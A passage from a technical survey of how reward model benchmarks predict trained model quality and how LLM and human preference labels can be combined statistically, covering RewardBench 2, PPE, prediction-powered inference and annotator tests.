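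The negative result for RewardBench has a similar weakness. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so they compared a narrow range of scores. Height is a poor predictor of skill among professional basketball players for the same reason. Selection alone would normally push a correlation towards zero rather than below it, but with nine models a negative value could easily be chance. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, as Malik and colleagues suspect.

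A more basic problem is that Arena visitors supplied the most predictive reference and also judged the trained chatbots, so a reward model that shares their taste for long, well-formatted answers gains on both measures. A simple rule in PPE that always prefers the longer answer is right on only 46% of the correctness pairs. In some of PPE's smaller languages, the same rule agrees with between 50% (Italian) and 67% (Spanish) of votes, though each of these languages has fewer than 200 pairs.

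Frick and colleagues adjusted the chatbots' Arena scores for style to check whether a shared taste for style explained the votes' advantage. The correlation with user votes fell slightly, while the correlation with correctness labels didn't change. Shared taste in style therefore explained some of the advantage, but apparently not most of it. The adjustment can't remove other shared preferences, such as a liking for agreement or for confident claims that a reader can't check.

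The prompts gave user votes another advantage. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same collection of Arena conversations as the PPE votes, and Arena visitors also wrote the prompts for the final comparison. The correctness labels, by contrast, cover exam questions and programming exercises. The experiment can't separate the effect of who voted from the effect of what the prompts were about. Labels from crowd workers or LLM judges might have predicted the outcome just as well if they had covered the Arena prompts.

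### How RewardBench 2 fixes its labels

Malik and colleagues judged outcomes mostly with answer keys and programs instead of votes. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has six domains, each with a different basis for its labels.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o marks each answer as accurate or not, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must agree on the best of four |
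| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Several LLMs vote on the right result, and the researchers check every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules about refusals, and the researchers check every item |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers write questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

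The total score is a plain average of the six domains, so one item in the precise instructions domain counts three times as much as one in Focus. In Ties, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This tests whether the model has strong, arbitrary preferences among right answers, which accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal.

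The safety labels depend most on the developer's policy. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request that developers disagree on, including requests to treat the chatbot as if it were human. This makes the labels more widely acceptable, but a reward model's score then doesn't measure how the model handles the disputed cases.

### Selecting answers and training on them

In the first of two tests, the small model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from seven standard benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest, as in best-of-N sampling. The average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

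The Factuality domain, whose labels come from two LLMs, best predicted the quality of the picks. Answer keys or programs grade six of the seven benchmarks, so shared LLM preferences can't easily explain this result. It is good evidence that LLM labels can be useful on questions of fact. However, the 113 reward models ranged from weak to very good, and a generally strong model tends to do well on any sensible test. A correlation over such a wide range doesn't show that a benchmark can distinguish between the leading models.

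In the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same small model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. During PPO training, the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model scores them, so the model can find answers that the reward model overrates. In the Arena experiment, which used DPO, all the answers existed before training began.

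The researchers also published these reward models' scores on other benchmarks, so we can compare several references on the same outcomes. The correlations below cover 14 of the 17 reward models. The researchers deliberately made the other three bad by training them on reversed labels.

| Reference | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (PPE) | 0.88 | −0.29 |
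| Correctness labels (PPE) | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

In best-of-N sampling, the votes predicted results about as well as the correctness labels did. This is surprising because the outcome mostly measured whether answers were correct, and two of the outcome benchmarks also supplied questions for PPE's correctness set. Arena votes therefore seem to capture more than what Arena visitors like. The small difference between 0.88 and 0.85 isn't meaningful, because the 14 reward models are closely related and so aren't 14 independent tests.

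Every reference would have misled a developer choosing a reward model for training. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6%, also gave the strongest best-of-N results, but PPO training with it raised the small model's average benchmark score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model that scored 55.5% on RewardBench 2 produced the best trained model, which averaged 60.7.

Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the model each reward model started from. The lower-scoring reward model started as a copy of the Tulu model they were training, while the higher-scoring one started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These two starting models share a base model but had different later training. All three reward models built on Llama Instruct did poorly in PPO. Two built on Tulu but trained on preference data with different prompts fell in between. The remaining nine matched the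 trained model in both starting model and prompts, and PPO with them produced scores between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 50% to 69%.

Once the lineage and prompts match, a reward model's higher score against any of these references seems to make little difference, at least above a modest standard. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

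The evidence for the lineage effect comes from one trained model and three mismatched reward models, so the effect may not hold generally. In the Arena experiment, a reward model from a different family, InternLM, produced the third-best Llama chatbot. DPO may be less sensitive to lineage than PPO because the chatbot can't search for new answers that the reward model overrates, but neither study tested this.

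Correlations like these also depend heavily on which reward models a study includes, so they mean little unless the reader knows the range of models. Adding back the three deliberately bad models changes RewardBench's correlation with the PPO results from −0.81 to +0.81, because the benchmark easily detects a reward model trained on reversed labels and those three then dominate the calculation.

### Why the choice of answers matters

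A reference consists of prompts and answers as well as labels, and poorly selected answers can ruin a benchmark even when every label is correct. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for mathematics, using 16 versions of a benchmark built from the same 500 problems. In every version the chosen answers were right and the rejected ones wrong, so the versions differed only in the selection of answers and the scoring.

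They tested 14 reward models on all 16 versions and compared the results with a measure of overoptimisation, the point at which a rising reward score no longer means better answers. The measure uses two curves like those from the gold reward model experiments described earlier. As selection by the reward model becomes stronger, g(x) tracks the reward model's own score and f(x) tracks true quality, for which the researchers used either a gold reward model or the share of correct answers. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

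$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and k is the largest distance tested. γ is 0 when the reward model's score follows true quality exactly. If the area under the true curve is 10 and the area between the curves is 2, γ is 0.2. Computing γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored answers, so a small benchmark that predicts it would save a lot of computation.

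The table shows how much of the variation in γ four of the versions explained (r²). The answers used to compute γ came from a model specialised in mathematics, and true quality was the share of correct answers.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
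| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first version copies the mathematics section of the original RewardBench and predicts almost nothing about the trained model's behaviour. People wrote short solutions, averaging 219 tokens, and did some steps in their heads, while GPT-4o's rewritten solutions averaged 407 tokens. When right and wrong answers look so different, a reward model can score well or badly because of length alone. Variety among the wrong answers also matters. With three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer, r² was 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three wrong answers from different models.

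This is another possible explanation for RewardBench's poor result in the Arena experiment. Its labels may be fine, while some of its pairs are too easy to tell apart by appearance. Similarly, if an expert-labelled benchmark and an LLM-labelled one contain different answers, we can learn little about experts and LLMs as labellers by comparing them.

Kim and colleagues computed γ on the same 500 problems that they used for the benchmarks, which probably makes the highest figures too optimistic. They also warn against choosing a design only because it predicts γ. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another that predicted γ less well explained over 83%. Because mathematics has answers that everyone accepts, the study can't show how to choose pairs when people's preferences differ.

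### Benchmarks close to the task

Benchmarks also predict the trained model's behaviour better when their subject matches the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a small model with another reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models' accuracy on the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for their accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench.

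*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for reward models that adapt to individual users, but with weaker evidence. The rank correlation between its scores and PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two rival benchmarks. The published values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, 0.37 can't be distinguished from zero.

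For LegalRewardBench, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write four answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two Chinese legal benchmarks. Ten reward models then each chose the answer they judged best. Ranking the reward models by the quality of their choices gave almost the same order as LegalRewardBench, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped (Spearman correlation 0.976).

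The differences in quality were small. Answers selected by the best reward model scored 54.3 on average, compared with 50.9 for the worst and 51.0 without any selection. The top three reward models were within 0.3 points of one another, too close to rank reliably with 100 questions. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the correlation is at least 0.9 in each set of 50 questions. The benchmark can probably distinguish strong legal reward models from weak ones, but another 100 questions might well change the order of models with similar scores.

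A best-of-4 test is also less demanding of a reward model than training is, because the reward model only has to choose among four ordinary answers. LegalRewardBench has one set of labels, made by Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked by law students, so we can't tell from the result whether the LLM's labelling or the students' check was necessary. That would require ranking the ten reward models separately by the LLM's labels and by labels from lawyers who had not seen the LLM's, and comparing both rankings with the outcome.

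### Three references and one outcome

The closest published comparison of references comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B with several generative reward models and scored the resulting models on eight benchmarks. They also measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, on PPE's user votes, and on HelpSteer3, whose labels come from paid annotators including specialists. Accuracy only weakly predicted the benchmark scores, with correlations of 0.38 for RewardBench 2, 0.22 for PPE and 0.37 for HelpSteer3.

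One reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for most of this weakness. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of Qwen3-14B's on all three references. Training with Qwen3-14B improved the chatbot, but training with RRM-32B made it worse even as the reward kept rising. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of about 0.81 for HelpSteer3, 0.66 for RewardBench 2 and 0.65 for PPE. Six models are too few to conclude that paid annotators did better than chat users, but it is clearer that none of the three references predicted RRM-32B's failure. This supports the conclusion of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different trained models.

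Lai and colleagues propose checking a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts. For example, when someone is upset about a bad presentation, a reward model may correctly prefer the kind reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. Training would then reward bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason correlated with the training results at 0.92 to 0.96.

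These high figures may partly reflect circularity, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons, using the annotators' comments where HelpSteer3 had them, and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched. The best trained model gained 7.8 points on average over the original Qwen3-8B, but the whole gain came from three conversation benchmarks graded by LLMs. Its scores fell slightly on the five benchmarks with fixed answers or automatic checks. The method may still work, since the reasons did identify the reward model that failed, but having people judge the trained models would be a more convincing test.

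### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment appears to compare how well labels from crowd workers, experts and LLM judges on the same preference pairs predict the quality of trained systems. There is almost no direct evidence on whether expert labels predict that quality better than cheaper labels do.

Such an experiment would need all the labellers to judge the same prompts and answers, so that only the source of the labels varies. The prompts should cover subjects where lay people and experts are likely to differ, such as medicine, and others where they probably agree. Several models should write the answers, including the one to be trained, and the researchers should keep pairs that labellers disagree on. Each group would label every pair without seeing the other groups' labels, and the LLM judges should come from model families unrelated to the reward models.

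The main practical difficulty is the number of reward models needed to compare references. Suppose one reference has a true correlation of 0.77 with the outcome, another has 0.60, and the two references correlate at 0.7 with each other. Researchers would need about 75 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to train a system with each.

Training only where the references disagree would require fewer training runs. Researchers could score many reward models against every reference and pick pairs that experts and crowd workers rank in opposite orders. They would then train a system with each reward model in a pair and see which reference had predicted the better system. Twenty separate pairs, or 40 training runs, would be enough to detect a large difference between the references. If the two were equally good, there would be only about a 4% chance of either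 one being right in 15 or more of the 20 cases. All the reward models should share the trained model's lineage, because differences in lineage could otherwise decide the result.

Users, experts and LLMs should then each compare the trained systems, and programs should check answers to questions with known solutions. Each reference will probably best predict the verdicts of its own kind of judge, so the most useful results are those where the reference and the judge are of different kinds. If expert labels predicted users' votes better than other users' votes did, even a developer who cares only about popularity would have a reason to pay for experts.

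For questions such as the one about ibuprofen and lisinopril, users should vote once after first reading the responses and again after learning which claims were false. If crowd labels predicted the first vote and expert labels predicted the second, the developer would have to choose which preference the reward model should represent.

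## Combining human and LLM labels in one reference

Few developers can afford expert labels for a whole benchmark, and ranking reward models by LLM labels alone can put them in the wrong order. A common compromise is to have an LLM label every pair and people label some of them. How well this works depends on which pairs people label and how the developer uses the human labels.

### Correcting LLM labels with a human-labelled sample

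Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones, which builds on older methods for surveys. The developer draws a random sample of pairs and has both people and the LLM label them. The sample shows how far the LLM labels distort a reward model's accuracy, and the developer corrects the result from the larger set by that amount:

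$$\hat a = \tilde a_N + (a_n - \tilde a_n)$$

Here ã_N is the reward model's accuracy on N pairs with only LLM labels. On the n pairs with both human and LLM labels, a_n is its accuracy against the human labels and ã_n is its accuracy against the LLM labels.

Suppose a reward model scores 0.82 on 5,000 LLM-labelled pairs. On 400 other pairs with both human and LLM labels, it scores 0.71 against the human labels and 0.81 against the LLM labels. The corrected estimate is 0.82 + (0.71 − 0.81) = 0.72.

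Rearranged, the same sum is 0.71 + (0.82 − 0.81). The human labels give 0.71. Based on the LLM labels, the 400 shared pairs seem slightly harder for this reward model than the rest, so the estimate rises by 0.01. The LLM labels only reduce the sampling error from drawing those 400 pairs.

Each reward model needs its own correction. In the earlier example of shared errors, the better model scored 74.5% and the worse one 81%, although their true accuracies were 85% and 80%. With error-free human labels, the correction would add about 10.5 points to the better model's score and subtract about 1 point from the worse model's, which would restore the right order.

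The precision of the estimate depends on how often the human and LLM labels differ. When they do, the reward model agrees with exactly one of them, so that pair contributes +1 or −1 to the correction. All other pairs contribute 0. If the labels differ on a share D of the shared pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D - 0.10^2}{400} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{5000}}$$

With D = 14%, this gives 0.019, compared with 0.023 from the 400 human labels alone. With D = 26%, it gives 0.026, so adding the LLM labels makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the LLM labels improve precision only when D is below about 20%.

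Comparing two reward models is harder for the LLM. Only pairs on which the two models choose different answers affect the gap between them, and a wrong label on such a pair takes a point from the model that was right and gives it to the other. If the models are nearly equal, the correction improves on human labels alone only when the LLM matches people on more than about three quarters of these pairs. These pairs are probably harder than average, so the LLM's overall agreement with people probably overstates its agreement on them.

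The method requires the shared pairs to come from the same population as the rest, and the developer must choose the LLM judge and its prompt beforehand. If they tune the prompt on the 400 shared pairs, the LLM will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. The correction removes only the LLM's bias relative to the human labels, so if the human labellers favour long answers, the corrected estimate will still be biased towards them.

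### Weighting the LLM labels

A developer can avoid the loss at D = 26% by giving the LLM labels less weight. The estimate becomes 0.71 + λ(0.82 − 0.81), where λ = 1 gives the full correction and λ = 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. The best λ depends on how closely the human and LLM labels agree, and the developer can estimate this λ from the shared pairs. The last column below shows how many human labels would be needed to match the precision of the weighted estimate without any LLM labels.

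| Human and LLM labels differ on | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 650 |
| 26% | 0.026 | 0.022 | 440 |
| 31% | 0.028 | 0.022 | 410 |

The best group of LLM judges on PPE matched 68.6% of Chatbot Arena votes, which is close to the situation in the last row. At that rate, 5,400 LLM labels are worth about ten human ones.

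Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, had more success with image classifiers. They estimated the accuracy of five classifiers by combining a few human labels with each classifier's confidence in its own answers. Adding the confidence scores helped about as much as collecting 50% more human labels. These scores can be useful even though they come from the model being evaluated, because the human labels correct its overconfidence.

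Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, say that gains from weighting are often small in practice. One reason is that a single weight covers all the data, although an LLM may be reliable on some items and misleading on others. Their version uses the LLM's labels only where they appear informative. On a reward model benchmark, it might use them for arithmetic and ignore them for poems. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) instead adjusts how much it relies on the LLM as human labels arrive, and uses only human labels if the LLM proves too inaccurate.

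### The limit on savings

However many LLM labels a developer adds, the savings have a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only these right-or-wrong results can beat the weighted estimate, and that it multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation, across pairs, between matching the human label and matching the LLM label. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the LLM judge is no more accurate than the model under test. The developer then still needs at least half as many human labels as without the LLM.

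In the first row of the table, the judge matches 86% of human labels and the reward model only 71%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. But even with unlimited LLM labels, the 400 human labels would be only as useful as about 690 human labels alone.

High agreement between people and the LLM doesn't guarantee that LLM labels will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a reward model matches 90% of the human labels and 90% of the LLM labels, but the two sets of mismatches are unrelated. The human and LLM labels then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet ρ is zero and the LLM labels add nothing. To be useful, an LLM judge has to identify the reward model's mistakes, which are few if the model is accurate.

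Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on real data. On multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It rose somewhat when the judge gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the tested model's task. An LLM judge with an expert's solution in its prompt may have this advantage over a reward model that sees only the two answers. Even a modest saving can be worthwhile when experts are expensive. The writers in the fiction study earned $7.50 per comparison, so the 250 extra labels in the first row would have cost about $1,900 at that rate.

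### Calibrating a panel of judges

Human labels can also show how far to trust each LLM judge. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li asks whether a developer with a panel of judges and some correct labels should keep all the judges or only the most accurate ones. The study used 38 to 174 judges on each of four benchmarks, including JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. It used half of the labels to estimate each judge's reliability and to fit a curve that turns the weighted votes into a probability, and the other half to test the result.

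Before this last step, called calibration, small panels did better. On JudgeBench, the three best judges together picked the right answer in 80.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38. After calibration, the full panels gave better probabilities than the five best judges on all four benchmarks, measured by average loss. The only exception in the main comparisons was a panel of ten on LLMBar. Li argues that weak judges help because their disagreement helps identify difficult pairs, and recommends keeping them if there are at least 30 labels for calibration.

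The reported losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. The loss on a pair is at least 0.69 when the right answer is given less than a 50% chance, so the full panel's average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means it made that mistake on at most about 2% of pairs. Before calibration, the panel was wrong on 26%. Calibration rescales a single score, which shouldn't remove nearly all the mistakes if the right answer is first in only half of the pairs. It could do so if almost every right answer had the same code in the data, because the fitted curve would then favour that code whatever the judges chose.

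In theory, if a developer knew exactly how each judge behaves, adding another judge's votes could never make the best combined probability worse. That argument doesn't depend on these figures, which are limited evidence of how much weak judges help in practice. A developer who needs one winner per pair may do better with a few good judges. One who wants probabilities can use a calibrated panel to supply the LLM labels for the corrected estimate, with one set of human labels to calibrate the panel and another to correct the estimate.

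### Testing whether an LLM can replace an annotator

The corrected estimate requires new human labels for each new set of pairs. Developers who would rather let an LLM take over need a rule for deciding when that is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the following procedure:

1. At least three people and the LLM label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
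2. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each item, how well that person and the LLM each agree with the remaining people.
3. The tester calculates how often the LLM does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. The LLM wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
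5. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the LLM does better than one annotator on 14 of 100 items, the annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 66. Counting ties for both, the shares are 80% for the LLM and 86% for the annotator. The LLM wins with the allowance for experts (p ≈ 0.01 before the correction for several tests) but loses with the allowance for crowd workers, because the result is then not significant (p ≈ 0.25).

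Passing therefore means the LLM is not much worse than a person, given what the person costs. The allowance is largest for experts because they are the most expensive, but in fields such as medicine a wrong label may also do the most harm, so a developer there could reasonably choose a smaller one.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed on most of the datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench, the only one made of preference pairs. GPT-4o won against none of the three experts on MT-Bench. When it reasoned step by step, it won against 40% of them on average across random subsets, less than the half required to pass.

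This looks worse than the 2023 MT-Bench result, where GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another. However, the alternative annotator test requires a statistically significant win, which is difficult when people often disagree. A failure may mean that the LLM is a poor substitute, or only that the human labels are too noisy for a good substitute to pass. Newer models might also pass where GPT-4o failed.

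An LLM can pass the test and still produce labels that are unsafe for comparing reward models. With enough items, the length-biased judge in the earlier example would pass, even though its labels reversed the ranking of two reward models.

### Keeping only unanimous labels

Some developers use agreement among LLMs to decide which labels to keep. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs from different companies compared pairs of corrections of ungrammatical sentences. The researchers kept the 2,400 pairs for which all three LLMs preferred the same correction and trained a reward model on them.

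Four people then checked 50 of the kept pairs and 50 that the researchers had discarded because the LLMs split two to one. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner in 31 kept pairs and 19 discarded ones. They agreed with the LLMs' verdict in 24 of the 31 kept pairs (77.4%) and with the LLM majority in 11 of the 19 discarded pairs (57.9%). Chance could easily produce this gap in such small samples. In a larger comparison with existing human labels, unanimous verdicts were also more accurate, at 83.1% compared with 79.0% for majority verdicts on all pairs. Part of that gain presumably comes from leaving out the harder pairs.

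This filter suits training data because discarding a pair does less harm than training the reward model on a wrong label, and LLMs can label more pairs cheaply. The filter is much less suitable for a test set. People rejected the panel's unanimous verdict in 7 of 31 cases, which is consistent with a true error rate between about 11% and 40%. Dropping the pairs on which the panel disagreed would also make the test easier and could favour reward models that resemble the panel.

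### Curation by people and LLMs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger role for people in building training data. People first verified the labels of a small set of pairs, and LLMs labelled many more using those verified labels as guidance. The developers trained a reward model on the result, looked for pairs where its predictions contradicted the human labels, and collected more pairs like them. In a second stage, which involved no human labelling, the developers used trained reward models to choose which further pairs to keep or relabel. They trained eight reward models on 26 million of the 40 million pairs in the full collection.

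Concentrating on a reward model's mistakes is an efficient way to improve it, but the same process would make a biased test. Some pairs would be included only because an earlier reward model agreed with their labels, which would give an advantage to new models trained in a similar way.

*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, used only human labels for its benchmark, CheemsBench, but combined human and GPT-4o labels in its training set, CheemsPreference. People labelled a small part of the training set and GPT-4o labelled a larger part. A reward model trained on the human labels was then used to filter GPT-4o's. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget for human labels, because an independent test can expose the effects of bad training labels, while bad test labels can raise a reward model's score without being noticed.

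### Sending difficult pairs to experts

Another option is to send experts only the items on which LLMs disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to improve a codebook of written rules for labelling what tutors say in lessons. Six LLMs applied an early version to 6,595 utterances. Experts then labelled some of the utterances on which the LLMs disagreed most and explained their choices, and an LLM revised the rules accordingly.

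LLMs matched 64.9% of the experts' labels with the revised codebook, compared with 57.8% with a codebook that experts had spent six months refining in the usual way. Benchmark makers could use the same method to improve the instructions for their annotators or LLM judges. But the study concerns labelling rules, and an LLM that still differs from experts on 35% of items is not yet good enough to serve as the reference by itself.

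Sending experts only the pairs on which LLM judges disagree is riskier when the resulting labels go straight into a test set, because the experts never see mistakes that all the judges share. Such mistakes are common because LLM judges' errors are strongly correlated. Dorner and colleagues warn of a similar problem with judges that abstain when unsure, which can bias an evaluation if the judge abstains more often for some models than for others.

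Suppose a panel of LLMs labels 1,000 pairs and is unanimous on 700 of them, but 70 of those unanimous labels are wrong. Experts label the other 300 correctly, so the combined reference is 93% correct. Reward model A is right on 90% of pairs, with its mistakes spread evenly across them. Reward model B is right on 88%, and its mistakes include all 70 pairs that are mislabeled in the reference.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
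|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 84.4% |
| Model B | 88% | 95% |

The 300 expert labels don't reveal this, because all the wrong labels are on pairs the experts never saw. Adding more LLMs would help only if one of them labeled those pairs correctly.

The developer can solve this problem by having experts also label a random 100 of the 700 unanimous pairs. They should find about ten wrong labels. Each sampled pair represents seven, so the developer can use the sample to correct each reward model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs, then combine it with the model's results on the 300 split pairs. On average, the resulting estimates equal the true accuracies, 90% and 88%. The standard error of the gap between the two models would be nearly four points, so the developer could not tell which model is better, but could tell that B's lead of more than ten points is false.

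The developer must draw this sample at random and know each pair's probability of being included. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining human and LLM labels assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. A developer who uses the labels already collected to choose the next pairs needs a method designed for that. It is simpler to draw the random sample before looking at where the LLMs disagree, then use the experts' remaining time on the pairs where they do.
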